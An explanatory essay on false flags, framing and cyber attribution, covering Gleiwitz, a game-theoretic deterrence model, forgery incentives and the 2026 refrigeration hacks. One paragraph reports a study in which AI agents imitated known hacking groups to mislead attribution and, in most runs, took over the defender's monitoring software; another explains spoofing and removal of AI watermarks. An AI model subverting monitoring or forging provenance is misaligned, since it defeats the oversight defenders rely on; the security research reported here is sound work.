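# False flags, framing and hiding behind the usual suspect

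## What false flags are and how blame is assigned

A false flag is an act that the culprit stages to look like the work of someone else, such as a rival state, a criminal gang, a company, or a person who does not exist. The tactic targets attribution, which means using both evidence and prior suspicion to decide who carried out an act. Armies, spies and police have long struggled with attribution, and computer networks have made it harder. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), a mathematical study of how to deter attackers who cannot be identified for certain, opens with a 2010 remark by William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not.

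Framing is planting evidence that implicates a particular innocent party. Most false flags involve some framing, but either can happen without the other. A hacker who signs a break-in with the name of an invented activist group is using a false flag but framing nobody, since the group doesn't exist. A police officer who slips drugs into a driver's pocket is framing the driver, but this isn't a false flag because the officer isn't acting in the driver's name.

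Hiding behind the usual suspect takes less work than framing someone, because the culprit doesn't have to forge clues. The usual suspect is the actor whom observers blame first because of its record. A culprit who expects this can commit the act, avoid leaving evidence of its own involvement, and rely on the suspicion that already exists. Investigators then have no forgery to find. Culprits can also combine the two tactics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence did so in the 2018 Olympic Destroyer attack, when it laid a false trail to North Korea, which was already notorious.

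### From ships' flags to Gleiwitz

Grammarphobia's *The true history of false flags* (2018) uses citations from the Oxford English Dictionary to show that the phrase began as a figure of speech. The earliest example, from 1569, is a religious tract that accuses a churchman named Gardiner of deceiving King Henry with a "false flagge of religion". The dictionary's first example of a real flag on a ship dates from 1824. The term is usually traced to pirates, who flew friendly colours to get close to merchant ships, as in The Conversation's *What are false flag attacks*. CJR's *How the term 'false flag' migrated to the right* (2018) holds that sailors used the phrase well before 1824, but offers no earlier example.

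In naval practice, a warship could fly a false flag to chase or escape an enemy, but it had to show its own colours immediately before attacking. A modern false flag breaks this rule, because the deception has to continue after the attack and mislead anyone trying to work out who did it. The dictionary's earliest record of the expression "false flag operation" is from 1982, when the journalist Robert Moss used it before a US Senate subcommittee. Moss was describing covert operations carried out under another country's label, such as the reported Soviet-directed manufacture of Western-looking weapons so that the West would be blamed for terrorism.

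In the best-known case, on the evening of 31 August 1939, members of the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. They posed as Polish soldiers and broadcast a call in Polish for armed struggle against Germany. DW's *Hitler's Germany invaded Poland 85 years ago* (2024) recounts that they murdered a Polish civilian prisoner and left his body there to present him as one of the attackers. Alfred Naujocks, an SS man who took part, described the planning in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials, which the history website PHDN reproduces. He said Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, had given the order about three weeks earlier because he wanted "actual proof" of Polish attacks for the foreign press and for propaganda at home.

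Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler told the Reichstag that Poland had committed fourteen border violations during the night, a claim recorded in German History in Documents and Images' *Alleged War Guilt*. Britain and France saw through the forgery and declared war on Germany two days later.

At Gleiwitz, the Nazis attacked their own side to create a pretext for retaliation. The Conversation reserves the term "false flag" for attacks of this kind. Writers on cyberattacks also use it when a culprit attacks a real enemy under another's name, hoping to escape punishment. Most of the cases that matter for attribution today are of this second kind.

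Conspiracy theorists also use the term. They called the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a false flag, and according to Grammarphobia, people now make the same accusation about many widely publicised shootings and bombings. This matters for assigning blame because a guilty party can make the accusation too. Baliga and colleagues point out that a state can avoid responsibility by imitating someone else or by pretending that someone else has imitated it.

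### Three ways to get it wrong

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution mistake. In their model, a defender receives a signal that stands for everything the defender knows about the origin of a possible attack. One signal means "business as usual". A false alarm occurs when the defender receives any other signal although nobody has attacked. A detection failure occurs when the defender receives the "business as usual" signal although somebody has attacked. Misidentification occurs when the defender notices a real attack but blames the wrong actor.

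The United States came close to a large false alarm on 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours after communications and radar became unreliable. Airlines canceled some 12,000 flights that day, according to *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage* (Edwards, 2026). Many people suspected a cyberattack. US security agencies saw none of the "footprints" that normally go with one, but *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (Ma, 2026) reported that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, still declined to rule it out completely two days later. More outages followed at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple, and on an internal network of the National Security Agency. The explanations collected in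 ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) were ordinary: a software bug at the bank, an internal update at Apple, and scheduled maintenance at the agency.

The flight stoppage also had an ordinary cause. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through the installation of a new router on a flawed fiber optic line. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Officials never declared an attack, so the error went no further than fear of one. A mistake in 2018 did go further, when the Democratic National Committee notified the FBI of what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to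 simulate such an attempt.

The standard example of non-detection is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers found the worm. It was infecting computers all over the world, but its designers had configured it to do damage only in conditions that matched Natanz. Baliga and colleagues class the case as a failure of detection, which it mostly was. But insofar as the Iranians suspected saboteurs at home, they were also blaming the wrong people, so a single attack can produce more than one of these errors.

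Misidentification nearly had military consequences in 1998. The US Department of Defense discovered intruders taking sensitive data from military networks while the country was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first attributed them to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In Baliga and colleagues' account of this investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, nobody planted evidence against Iraq, and investigators suspected it because of the attacks' route and the tensions at the time.

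False flags, framing and hiding behind the usual suspect are all attempts to cause this last error. The culprit accepts that the victim will notice the attack, and tries to control whom the victim blames.

### What counts as a clue

In a cyberattack, the clues may include the systems the attacker chose, the location of the servers, and the language and style of the malicious code. When the question is which AI model produced a text or an image, or which model somebody copied, the clues are different, and describing them requires some terminology.

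A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a model's operator deliberately puts into its output, for instance by making certain words slightly more frequent. A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour, weights or output that people use to recognise the model, whether or not the pattern is intentional.

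A file can also carry a provenance record, which is signed data giving the file's origin and the changes people have made to it. The digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute for that exact data, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

An attacker can forge or remove the marks that identify a source. Forgery, which watermark researchers call spoofing, makes a mark or clue point to an innocent source. Removal hides the true source without blaming anyone else. Even a genuine watermark may not show who was using the model it identifies.

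### Combining suspicion with evidence

Observers assign blame based on both the clue and their prior suspicion of each actor, meaning the probability of guilt they gave that actor before seeing the clue. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two. The updated probability that a suspect is guilty is the prior suspicion multiplied by the probability that the clue would appear if that suspect were guilty, divided by the sum of these products over all the suspects.

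Take two suspects, one of whom must have done it. A has a bad record and a prior of 0.8, and B has a prior of 0.2. Investigators find a clue, say a piece of code of a kind that A often uses. It appears with probability 0.6 if A is guilty and 0.1 if B is. Then

P(A is guilty, given the clue) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96.

In a hundred such cases, A would be guilty in 80 and leave the clue in 48 of those. B would be guilty in the other 20 and leave the clue in 2. A would therefore be guilty in 48 of the 50 cases with the clue.

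The 0.96 depends on both the clue and A's reputation. With equal priors, the same clue would give A a probability of about 0.86. With the priors reversed, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, it would give A only 0.60. Two investigators with different priors can therefore agree on every technical detail of an attack and still disagree about who did it.

Baliga and colleagues use a more general version of the same calculation. The probability that attacker i is guilty, once the defender has seen a given signal, is

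γpᵢπᵢ / (nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)).

Here n is the number of possible attackers and γ is the chance that one of them, picked at random, gets an opportunity to strike. The term pᵢ is the probability that attacker i uses the opportunity, πᵢ is the probability of the signal if i attacked, and π₀ is its probability if nobody attacked. The sum runs over all n possible attackers. If the signal never appears without an attack, π₀ is zero, γ cancels, and the formula reduces to the two-suspect calculation above, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the values of p.

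The general version also allows for false alarms. If there is an even chance that nobody attacked, A's prior falls to 0.4 and B's to 0.1. If accidents produce the clue with probability 0.1, then once the clue appears, the probability that A is guilty is 0.80 instead of 0.96, and there is about a one in six chance that nobody attacked. The general version also explains where prior suspicion comes from. The values of p are the defender's expectations about how each attacker behaves, so attribution depends on a judgment about the actors as well as on forensic skill.

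The 0.96 also holds only if nobody plants the clue. The 0.1 is the chance that B leaves A's kind of code behind by coincidence. If B copies it deliberately, B will leave it far more often, so the clue is weaker evidence against A.

B may not need to plant the clue. If investigators search for it, the chance that they do not find it is 0.4 if A is guilty and 0.9 if B is. Not finding it lowers the probability that A is guilty from 0.8 to 0.64, so A is still the leading suspect even though B may be guilty.

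## How one suspect's reputation shelters the others

In the two-suspect example, A remained the leading suspect even after investigators searched for A's usual code and found none. B can predict this. If it expects the victim to blame A, it has less to fear from attacking and reason to attack more often. Baliga and colleagues model what happens when every potential attacker reasons this way and the victim knows it. Nobody plants evidence in the basic version of their model, and forgery is added only in a later extension.

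### Attackers, signals and punishments

The model has n potential attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one randomly chosen attacker gets an opportunity to strike; otherwise nobody does. That attacker decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it, so x is the gain as a fraction of the loss from punishment. Only the attacker knows its x. The defender loses K when somebody attacks. For each attacker it punishes, it gains y if that attacker is guilty and y − 1 if not. Because y lies between 0 and 1, the defender benefits from punishing a guilty attacker but is worse off after punishing an innocent one. Only the defender knows y. K is larger than any possible y, so the defender would rather have no attack than an attack for which it punishes the guilty attacker.

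An attacker strikes when x is greater than the extra risk of punishment that comes from striking. This extra risk is the attacker's cutoff:

x\*ᵢ = Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) rᵢˢ

Here πᵢˢ is the probability of signal s if attacker i strikes, π₀ˢ is its probability if nobody does, and rᵢˢ is the probability that the defender punishes i after seeing s. The sum is over all signals. Suppose only one signal leads to punishment. It appears with probability 0.8 if i attacks and 0.1 if nobody does, and the defender punishes i half the time it appears. The cutoff is (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.35, so i attacks only if its gain is more than 35% of what it would lose by being punished. The formula subtracts π₀ˢ because a false alarm could get i punished even if it didn't attack.

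The defender's side starts from the belief formula in the previous section. Call its result βᵢˢ, the probability that i is guilty once the defender has seen signal s. Punishing i brings y with probability βᵢˢ and y − 1 otherwise, which averages out at y − (1 − βᵢˢ). The defender therefore punishes i when

y > 1 − βᵢˢ,

that is, when the benefit of punishing is greater than the probability that i is innocent. A defender with a y of 0.4 has to be more than 60% sure. Nothing in the rules prevents it from punishing two attackers for the same attack, but it would never do so if y were always below one half, since two suspects can't both be more than 50% likely to be guilty.

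An equilibrium is a set of attack and punishment rates at which nobody would gain by changing their own behaviour and the defender's expectations about each attacker are correct.

### How aggression spreads

Suppose there are two attackers, A and B, no false alarms, and a single signal that appears whenever either of them attacks. The signal doesn't show which of them attacked, so the probability that B is guilty is B's share of the attacks. If A and B each use 30% of their opportunities, that probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. If A's rate rises to 90%, it drops to 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25, even though B's behavior and the evidence haven't changed.

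Suppose also that the defender's y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8. When B's probability of guilt is 0.5, the defender punishes B if y is above 0.5, which happens with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. When B's probability of guilt falls to 0.25, y has to be above 0.75, which happens with probability 0.05 / 0.8 = 0.0625. A's new aggression has cut B's risk of being punished after an attack to a sixth of what it was.

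These figures hold B's attack rate fixed at 0.3, but B has little reason to keep it there. Suppose B's gain from an attack is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.536, chosen so that B attacks 30% of the time when its risk of punishment is 0.375. With a risk of only 0.0625, B would want to attack 88% of the time, but the defender would expect this and suspect B more. If A's attack rate stays at 0.9, B and the defender settle where B attacks about 57% of the time, the defender thinks B guilty with probability 0.39, and B's risk of punishment is 0.23. B then attacks nearly twice as often as it did at first, and its risk per attack is still below the original 0.375.

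Baliga and colleagues prove the general result for any number of attackers and signals. They call an attacker more aggressive if its gains from attacking tend to be larger. When one attacker becomes more aggressive in this sense, none of the others attacks less in the new equilibrium, and typically they all attack more. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The first attacker strikes more often.
2. After any sign of an attack, the defender suspects this attacker more and each of the others less.
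3. The defender punishes the others less often after an attack, so their cutoffs fall.
4. The others attack for smaller gains than before, which draws some suspicion back onto them and away from the first attacker.

Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that when one party does more of something, doing more of it becomes more worthwhile for the others too.

The total risk that B faces may still go up, because the defender has more occasions to blame B by mistake if A attacks more often. But B can't prevent those mistakes by not attacking, so they don't affect its decision. That decision depends on how much attacking would add to B's risk.

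Alexander Wolitzky, one of the three economists and political scientists behind the model, said in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that a country whose first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran "impunity". He sees the same problem when several firms pollute a river and the authorities single out one of them. The paper applies the argument to the 2018 US National Defense Strategy, which proposed focusing on China and Russia. That focus encourages other countries to attack, and their attacks make China and Russia less suspect, which gives those two new opportunities to attack as well.

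A bad reputation restrains the attacker that has it. When the evidence works the same way for all attackers, the inherently more aggressive one attacks more often, but only for a larger gain, because the defender is more willing to punish it. The attackers' attack rates therefore differ less than their aggressiveness does. A defender that ruled out a mild-looking attacker entirely would encourage it to attack freely.

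The chain can also start with a change in the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers and Iran is the defender. There is a one in three chance each that Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody gets an opportunity to attack, and Iran must be more than 75% sure who did it before it punishes anyone. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The other two thirds of Israeli attacks produce an "Israeli" signal, but so do a third of Saudi attacks. The remaining third of Saudi attacks produce a "Saudi" signal, which nothing else can cause. In equilibrium, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50%, and Iran punishes whichever country the signal points to.

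Iran then improves its detection so that it never misses an Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks look Saudi. At the old attack rates, the probability that Saudi Arabia is guilty after a "Saudi" signal is now only 0.38, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks look Israeli, and the probability that Israel is guilty after an "Israeli" signal falls from 0.76 to 0.62. This is also below Iran's threshold for punishment, so Israel can attack whenever it likes too. Iran now detects and suffers more attacks than before, and punishes none of them.

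### Why there is only one equilibrium

If every attacker encourages the others, it might seem that attacks could settle at several different levels, some low and some high. Models of crime waves often have this feature. More crime stretches the police thinner, which makes each further crime safer, so one town can stay at a low crime rate while an otherwise identical town stays at a high one.

The deterrence model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on attackers' relative rates of attack. If A and B both double their rates from 0.3 to 0.6, each is still the culprit in a given attack with probability 0.5, and each faces as much punishment per attack as before. If false alarms are possible, both face more punishment per attack, because a given signal is more likely to come from a real attack.

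The proof builds on this. If there were two equilibria, the attacker whose rate rose by the largest proportion from the first to the second would account for at least as large a share of the attacks in the second. The defender would then suspect it at least as much after every signal and punish it at least as readily. But an attacker that faces at least as much punishment has no reason to attack more, so the second equilibrium can't exist.

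In the worked example, the same effect limits B to attacking 57% of the time, though it would prefer 88%. An attacker can hide behind another's reputation only while it attacks less often than the other does.

### Iraq and the teenagers

In the model's terms, investigators blamed Iraq for the 1998 Solar Sunrise intrusions, which three teenagers had carried out, because they expected far more attacks from Iraq than from teenagers. Given that expectation, the route through Abu Dhabi was enough to make Iraq the main suspect, even though it also fitted teenagers.

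The case supports only half of the theory. Iraq's reputation drew blame away from the culprits, but Baliga and colleagues report no evidence that the teenagers attacked because they expected Iraq to be blamed.

The paper does draw a lesson about deterring Iraq from this kind of mistake, which should make the United States doubt its ability to tell Iraqi attacks from those of independent hackers. If that doubt makes it unwilling to respond to a real Iraqi attack, it would be better off unable to detect independent hackers at all. The hackers weren't facing retaliation anyway, so their incentives wouldn't change, and any attack the United States did detect would more clearly be Iraq's. More generally, in the model, an attack that the defender detects but can't attribute confidently enough to punish harms deterrence more than one it never detects.

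### The refrigeration hacks of 2026

Over the past few months, hackers have sabotaged refrigeration in the United States and across Europe. Starting in August, freezers stopped working at six or more American military commissaries, the grocery shops on bases. French shops were next, on the night of 11–12 October. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that a further wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of the French national blood service.

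Some observers suspected Russia. The Telegram channel Cyber Pulse wrote on 3 November that the technique and the targets strongly resembled earlier attacks by Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian hacking group. That evening NoName057(16), an allied group, posted an AI-generated video in which the two groups took credit. Shakirov (2026), who reconstructed this timeline in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, doubts the claim. The video contained no specific evidence, and the groups had said nothing during weeks of news coverage, although they normally claim their attacks at once. They had also never hit so many systems of one type. Shakirov guesses that they liked Cyber Pulse's theory and adopted it for the publicity.

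On 9 November France blamed Iran for the October attack on about 700 sites. The attackers had changed the defrosting settings to high temperatures, which spoiled large amounts of food and started at least 15 fires. *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) attributes the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, published the report on behalf of the government's cyber agency, the military's cyber forces and the intelligence services.

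In *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics*, Uren (2026) was surprised because the attacks had "felt very Russian". American officials, however, already suspected Iran of the commissary hacks, according to *Is Iran hacking freezers on U.S. military bases?* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter that summarised reporting by the news site Nextgov.

France's accusation covers less than the headlines suggest:

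| Incident | Did France attribute it? |
|---|---|
| Freezers at US military commissaries, from August | No |
| About 700 French sites, 11–12 October | Yes, to Shahid Kaveh |
| Small French hydroelectric plants, at the same time | Yes, as part of the same attack |
| Businesses in at least 11 European countries, early November | No |
| French blood service, early November | No |

The report also blames a second Revolutionary Guard unit, Shahid Shoostari, for earlier operations against the magazine Charlie Hebdo and a video display company working for the 2024 Paris Olympics. A later Irish Times headline, *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), is broader than the French finding, which covers only the October attack in France.

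CERT-FR lists four pieces of evidence. The attackers' infrastructure was also used in the same period to scout Schneider Electric industrial equipment, with techniques that France associates with Shahid Kaveh. The attackers used FOFA, a scanning tool that the unit usually uses. CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October. Investigators also found traces of Farsi in the infrastructure. Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026) reported that the Paris prosecutor also cited internet addresses leading to terminals in Iran.

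Some of this evidence would fit other culprits too. Anyone can use FOFA or leave some Farsi behind, and the scouting points to Shahid Kaveh only if the techniques are typical of it. The evidence is stronger taken together, and the unit was also a natural suspect because it had claimed a sabotage campaign in March and April 2026 that affected Israeli refrigeration equipment. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation malicious and baseless. It also condemned what it called a worn-out habit of accusing Iran (Xinhua, *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque*, 2026), a complaint any usual suspect can make, whether innocent or guilty.

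If the French are right, Russia's reputation briefly drew suspicion away from Iran. Nothing published shows that the attackers intended this. None of the evidence is a planted clue pointing to Russia, and CyberbanNews publicized the attack two days after it began, which hardly suggests a plan to let Russia take the credit. The Russian theory came first from people who compared styles, and then from Russian groups that willingly accepted the blame.

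### Convicting by reputation

Courts have long faced a similar problem. US federal rules of evidence generally bar prosecutors from using a defendant's bad character to show that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. The usual reason is that jurors may unfairly give a criminal record too much weight. Economists and legal scholars have added an argument about deterrence.

Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer, in *Crime and Prejudice* (1994), modelled trials in which jurors may learn about a defendant's past, and showed that admitting such evidence can weaken deterrence. Jurors who know of a bad record may convict on weak evidence, so a person with a record runs a high risk of conviction even when innocent and gains little by staying out of trouble. Chris Sanchirico, in *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001), argued that the ban on character evidence makes most sense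 if trials are meant to influence how people behave outside court. Committing a crime tends to produce fingerprints and witnesses, which gives people a reason not to commit it, but a person's past record is the same either way.

The attacker's cutoff reflects the same idea, since it depends only on how much an attack raises the risk of punishment. Suppose a court would convict a man who has a criminal record with probability 0.6 if he committed a burglary and 0.5 if he didn't. Obeying the law lowers his risk by 0.1. For a neighbour with no record, the figures might be 0.4 and 0.05, so obeying the law lowers the risk by 0.35. The neighbour is less likely to be convicted in either case, but has more to lose by offending.

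A suspect's record can also strengthen deterrence. This happens when it helps to convict guilty people who would otherwise go free and rarely leads to the conviction of innocent ones, because it then widens the difference between the chance of conviction for the guilty and for the innocent. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, this is the only effect that suspicion has on the suspect, so a more suspected attacker needs a larger gain before it attacks. Baliga and colleagues point out that the attackers in their model could be criminal suspects and the defender a judge. Their contribution to the legal debate concerns the other suspects, whom earlier models of deterrence had mostly left out. When a judge convicts one man on his reputation, everyone else in town learns that he is likely to be blamed for their crimes.

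### One attack at a time

The model's result for the notorious suspect differs from the legal scholars' conclusion because the model allows only one attack opportunity at a time. Nobody else can strike while an attacker is deciding whether to, so an attacker that holds back can be punished only after a false alarm. The man with a record is worse off because he can also be blamed for burglaries that other people commit while he stays at home.

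Baliga and colleagues defend the assumption by imagining that each attacker's opportunities arrive at random moments, independently of everyone else's, so that two never coincide exactly. They say the model still works with simultaneous attacks if the costs and benefits of each attack simply add up and the signals from different attacks are independent.

Both conditions can fail. Suppose that any attack, whoever makes it, brings punishment on A with probability 0.7, and that the defender can punish A only once. If nobody else is attacking, A's own attack raises its risk of punishment from 0 to 0.7. If B is attacking anyway, A's risk is already 0.7, and joining in raises it only to 0.91. Abstaining then spares A a risk of 0.21, less than a third of what it would if B were not attacking. B's attacks therefore encourage A to attack, because A expects to be blamed for them anyway. This is a second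 way aggression can spread, and the model doesn't include it.

The refrigeration hacks look more like this second situation. Observers treated the incidents as one series, so evidence about the October attack influences whom people blame for the others. The effects of punishments may not simply add up either. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) reported that France threatened Iran with further EU sanctions during a war that had begun in February. Another round of sanctions may do little additional harm to a country already at war and under sanctions, so that country may gain little by not hacking French freezers.

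### A defender who reasons by Bayes' rule

The other large assumption, which Baliga and colleagues don't test, is that the defender updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts from correct expectations about how often each attacker strikes. Part of their result doesn't depend on this, because B gains from A's aggression as long as the defender suspects B less when A's reputation gets worse. Most people who assign blame probably do that, even if their estimates are crude. A defender that judged each case on the clues alone would give B no such shelter, but it would also make worse guesses.

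These limits depend on the assumption that the defender's beliefs keep up with the suspects' behaviour. In the worked example, the defender notices that B has become more active, and its renewed suspicion keeps B to attacking 57% of the time. If the defender went on believing that B attacks 30% of the time, B's risk would stay at 0.0625, and B would attack 88% of the time for as long as the belief lasted. An outdated belief about A can also protect B. If A goes back to attacking 30% of the time and the defender still expects 90%, B keeps its low risk, and A is blamed for attacks that it no longer makes. Reputations often outlast the behaviour that earned them, so one suspect's reputation may shelter the others more in practice than in the model.

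The defender also needs a complete list of suspects. In the model, it knows how many potential attackers there are and what to expect from each. The Solar Sunrise investigators, by contrast, had no particular reason to consider the teenagers. A defender assigns zero probability of guilt to anyone who isn't on the list, whatever the signal, so all the blame falls on the known suspects.

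## Whom a forger imitates and when planted evidence pays

In the basic model, the culprit doesn't tamper with the evidence and relies on other attackers' reputations. Baliga and colleagues also study an extension in which only one attacker, the mimic, can try to make its attack look like someone else's. If several attackers could do this, each would have a reason to imitate whomever the others were imitating, and the model could have several possible outcomes, each with a different attacker as the favourite to frame.

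### Choosing a target

Attackers in the extension differ in how often the defender notices their attacks and in how often a noticed attack points to the right culprit. When the evidence points to the wrong culprit, it is equally likely to point to any of the other attackers. The mimic has a separate success rate for each attacker it might imitate. If an imitation fails, the evidence points at random to one of the remaining attackers, possibly the mimic itself. Imitation doesn't make the mimic's attacks harder to notice.

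The mimic wants the evidence to point wherever the defender will suspect the mimic least. Evidence against a target can come from the target's own attacks, from the mimic's forgeries, from other attacks that the defender misreads, or from false alarms. The defender knows how common each of these is, so the probability that the mimic is guilty is the share of such evidence that comes from forgeries. That share is small when the target produces plenty of the evidence itself, in proportion to

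pᵢ × δᵢ × ρᵢ,

where pᵢ is the target's attack rate, δᵢ the probability that the defender notices its attack, and ρᵢ the probability that a noticed attack points to it.

Most of the paper's Proposition 6 follows from this product. Other things being equal, the mimic imitates a target more often if the target is more aggressive, easier to detect or easier to identify. It also prefers a target that is easier to imitate, because a failed imitation leaves evidence that puts the mimic in more danger. The proposition doesn't settle the choice between a target that is more aggressive and one that is easier to imitate.

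Aggressive actors attract imitation, as North Korea did in 2018. More surprisingly, so do actors whose attacks are easy to identify, though they might expect their clear habits to protect them. Suppose C and D are equally aggressive, and the defender notices 100 attacks by each. C has clear habits, so 90 of its attacks point to C, 5 to D and 5 to the mimic. D's attacks are harder to place: 50 point to D, 25 to C and 25 to the mimic. The mimic makes 20 attacks and can imitate either of them perfectly. If it always imitates C, the evidence points to C 135 times, and the mimic is guilty in 15% of those cases. If it always imitates D, the evidence points to D only 75 times, and the mimic is guilty in 27% of those cases. The mimic is therefore better hidden when it imitates C, because evidence against C is more believable.

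The mimic won't imitate C every time, because each forgery increases the share of the evidence against C that comes from the mimic. It does best when the defender suspects it equally whichever attacker the evidence points to. In this example, it imitates C in about 11 or 12 of the 20 attacks and D in 5 or 6, and leaves the other 3 undisguised. The undisguised attacks are no riskier than the rest, because 30 attacks by C and D also point to the mimic by mistake.

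A target with clear habits may also be easier to copy once researchers have published those habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to act like five well-known hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea, using descriptions from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. In ten experiments on a simulated company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used were documented for the group they were imitating. The researchers, led by a security company, conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But matching a catalogue is easier than fooling an analyst, because hacking groups share many techniques. In eight of the ten experiments, the agents also took over the defender's own monitoring software, a habit found in none of the five profiles that might give an imitator away.

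### How much forgery a clue can bear

The earlier two-suspect example shows what forgery does to the clue itself. A has a prior of 0.8 and B has 0.2, and A's kind of code turns up in 60% of A's attacks and, by coincidence, in 10% of B's. Suppose B can now plant the code, and that it turns up 90% of the time when B tries. If B always tries, then

P(A is guilty, given the clue) = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.66 = 0.73,

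down from 0.96. In a hundred cases, A still leaves the clue 48 times, but B now leaves it 18 times instead of twice.

Suppose the defender punishes a suspect only if it has found a clue and is more than 75% sure of that suspect's guilt. If B never forges, the defender punishes A whenever it finds the code. If B always forges, finding the code leads to no punishment, because the probability of guilt is then 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. B's forgeries therefore also protect A in the 48 cases where A is guilty and has left real evidence.

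The rule that the defender must have found a clue matters here, because A's reputation alone puts its probability of guilt at 0.8. Finding A's code lowers that probability, since B leaves the code more reliably than A does, while not finding it would raise the probability to 0.94. Few courts or governments would punish a suspect because its usual traces were missing.

B can keep the clue useful by planting it less often. If B tries to plant it in a fraction t of its attacks, the clue appears after 0.1 + 0.8t of them. The defender's certainty about A falls to 0.75, the minimum for action, when the clue appears after 80% of B's attacks, so B can try in up to 87.5% of them. This limit depends on A's reputation. If the prior on A were above about 0.82, B could try every time and the defender would still punish A, which is another reason to frame a notorious attacker.

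### Escaping punishment and getting a rival punished

B is never in danger of punishment in this example. Even without forgery, its probability of guilt is at most 0.36, which it reaches when the defender looks for A's code and doesn't find it. The 87.5% limit therefore matters if B wants the defender to punish A, but not if B only wants to escape punishment, since it can do that without planting anything.

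An attacker that only wants to escape can succeed by causing confusion. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, the attackers behind a false flag may aim to weaken public confidence in the attribution and so reduce the political will to respond. They may not expect to fool intelligence services, which have sources besides the technical traces.

An attacker that wants its rival punished needs the defender to believe the forgery. Tim Maurer, a specialist in cyber policy, pointed out in an interview with The Cipher Brief (2017) that when an attacker imitates a real actor, any retaliation hits that actor. Attackers in the 2020 model don't care what happens to one another, so the model covers only those that forge evidence to escape punishment themselves.

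The model is easy to extend. Let z be what B gains when the defender punishes A, measured on the same scale as B's gain from the attack. B's cutoff, the smallest gain for which it will attack, becomes

(rise in B's own risk of punishment) − z × (rise in A's risk of punishment).

Suppose an attack by B raises B's own risk by 0.2 and A's by 0.5. If B doesn't care about A, z is 0 and the cutoff is 0.2. If z is 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.05. If z is 0.5, it is −0.05, so B will attack even at a small loss. A culprit with a negative cutoff may attack targets it has no wish to harm, including its own side, as the SS did at Gleiwitz.

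This change also means that a tougher policy can encourage B to attack. In the 2020 model, every attacker attacks less, or at least no more, when the defender becomes readier to punish. Suppose that z is 0.3 and that a tougher policy raises B's added risk from 0.2 to 0.25 and A's from 0.5 to 0.8. B's cutoff then drops from 0.05 to 0.01, which makes B readier to attack. A's reputation now also helps B by making the defender more likely to punish A. The paper's proof that there is only one equilibrium assumes that attackers care only about their own punishment, so it no longer applies as it stands.

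If B loses nothing by planting evidence, it has no reason to stay within the 87.5% limit. B gains by planting the clue in any single attack, but if it does so every time, the clue becomes useless. B can be restrained if planting also involves a loss. Suppose z is 1 and B loses 0.2 on the same scale each time it plants the clue. Planting raises the chance that the clue appears from 0.1 to 0.9. In equilibrium, B plants the clue in 87.5% of its attacks, and the defender punishes A a quarter of the time the clue appears, so B's expected gain from planting equals its loss (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). A is punished with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 after one of its own attacks and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 after one of B's. Because A is in more danger from B's attacks than from its own, it has little reason to behave well.

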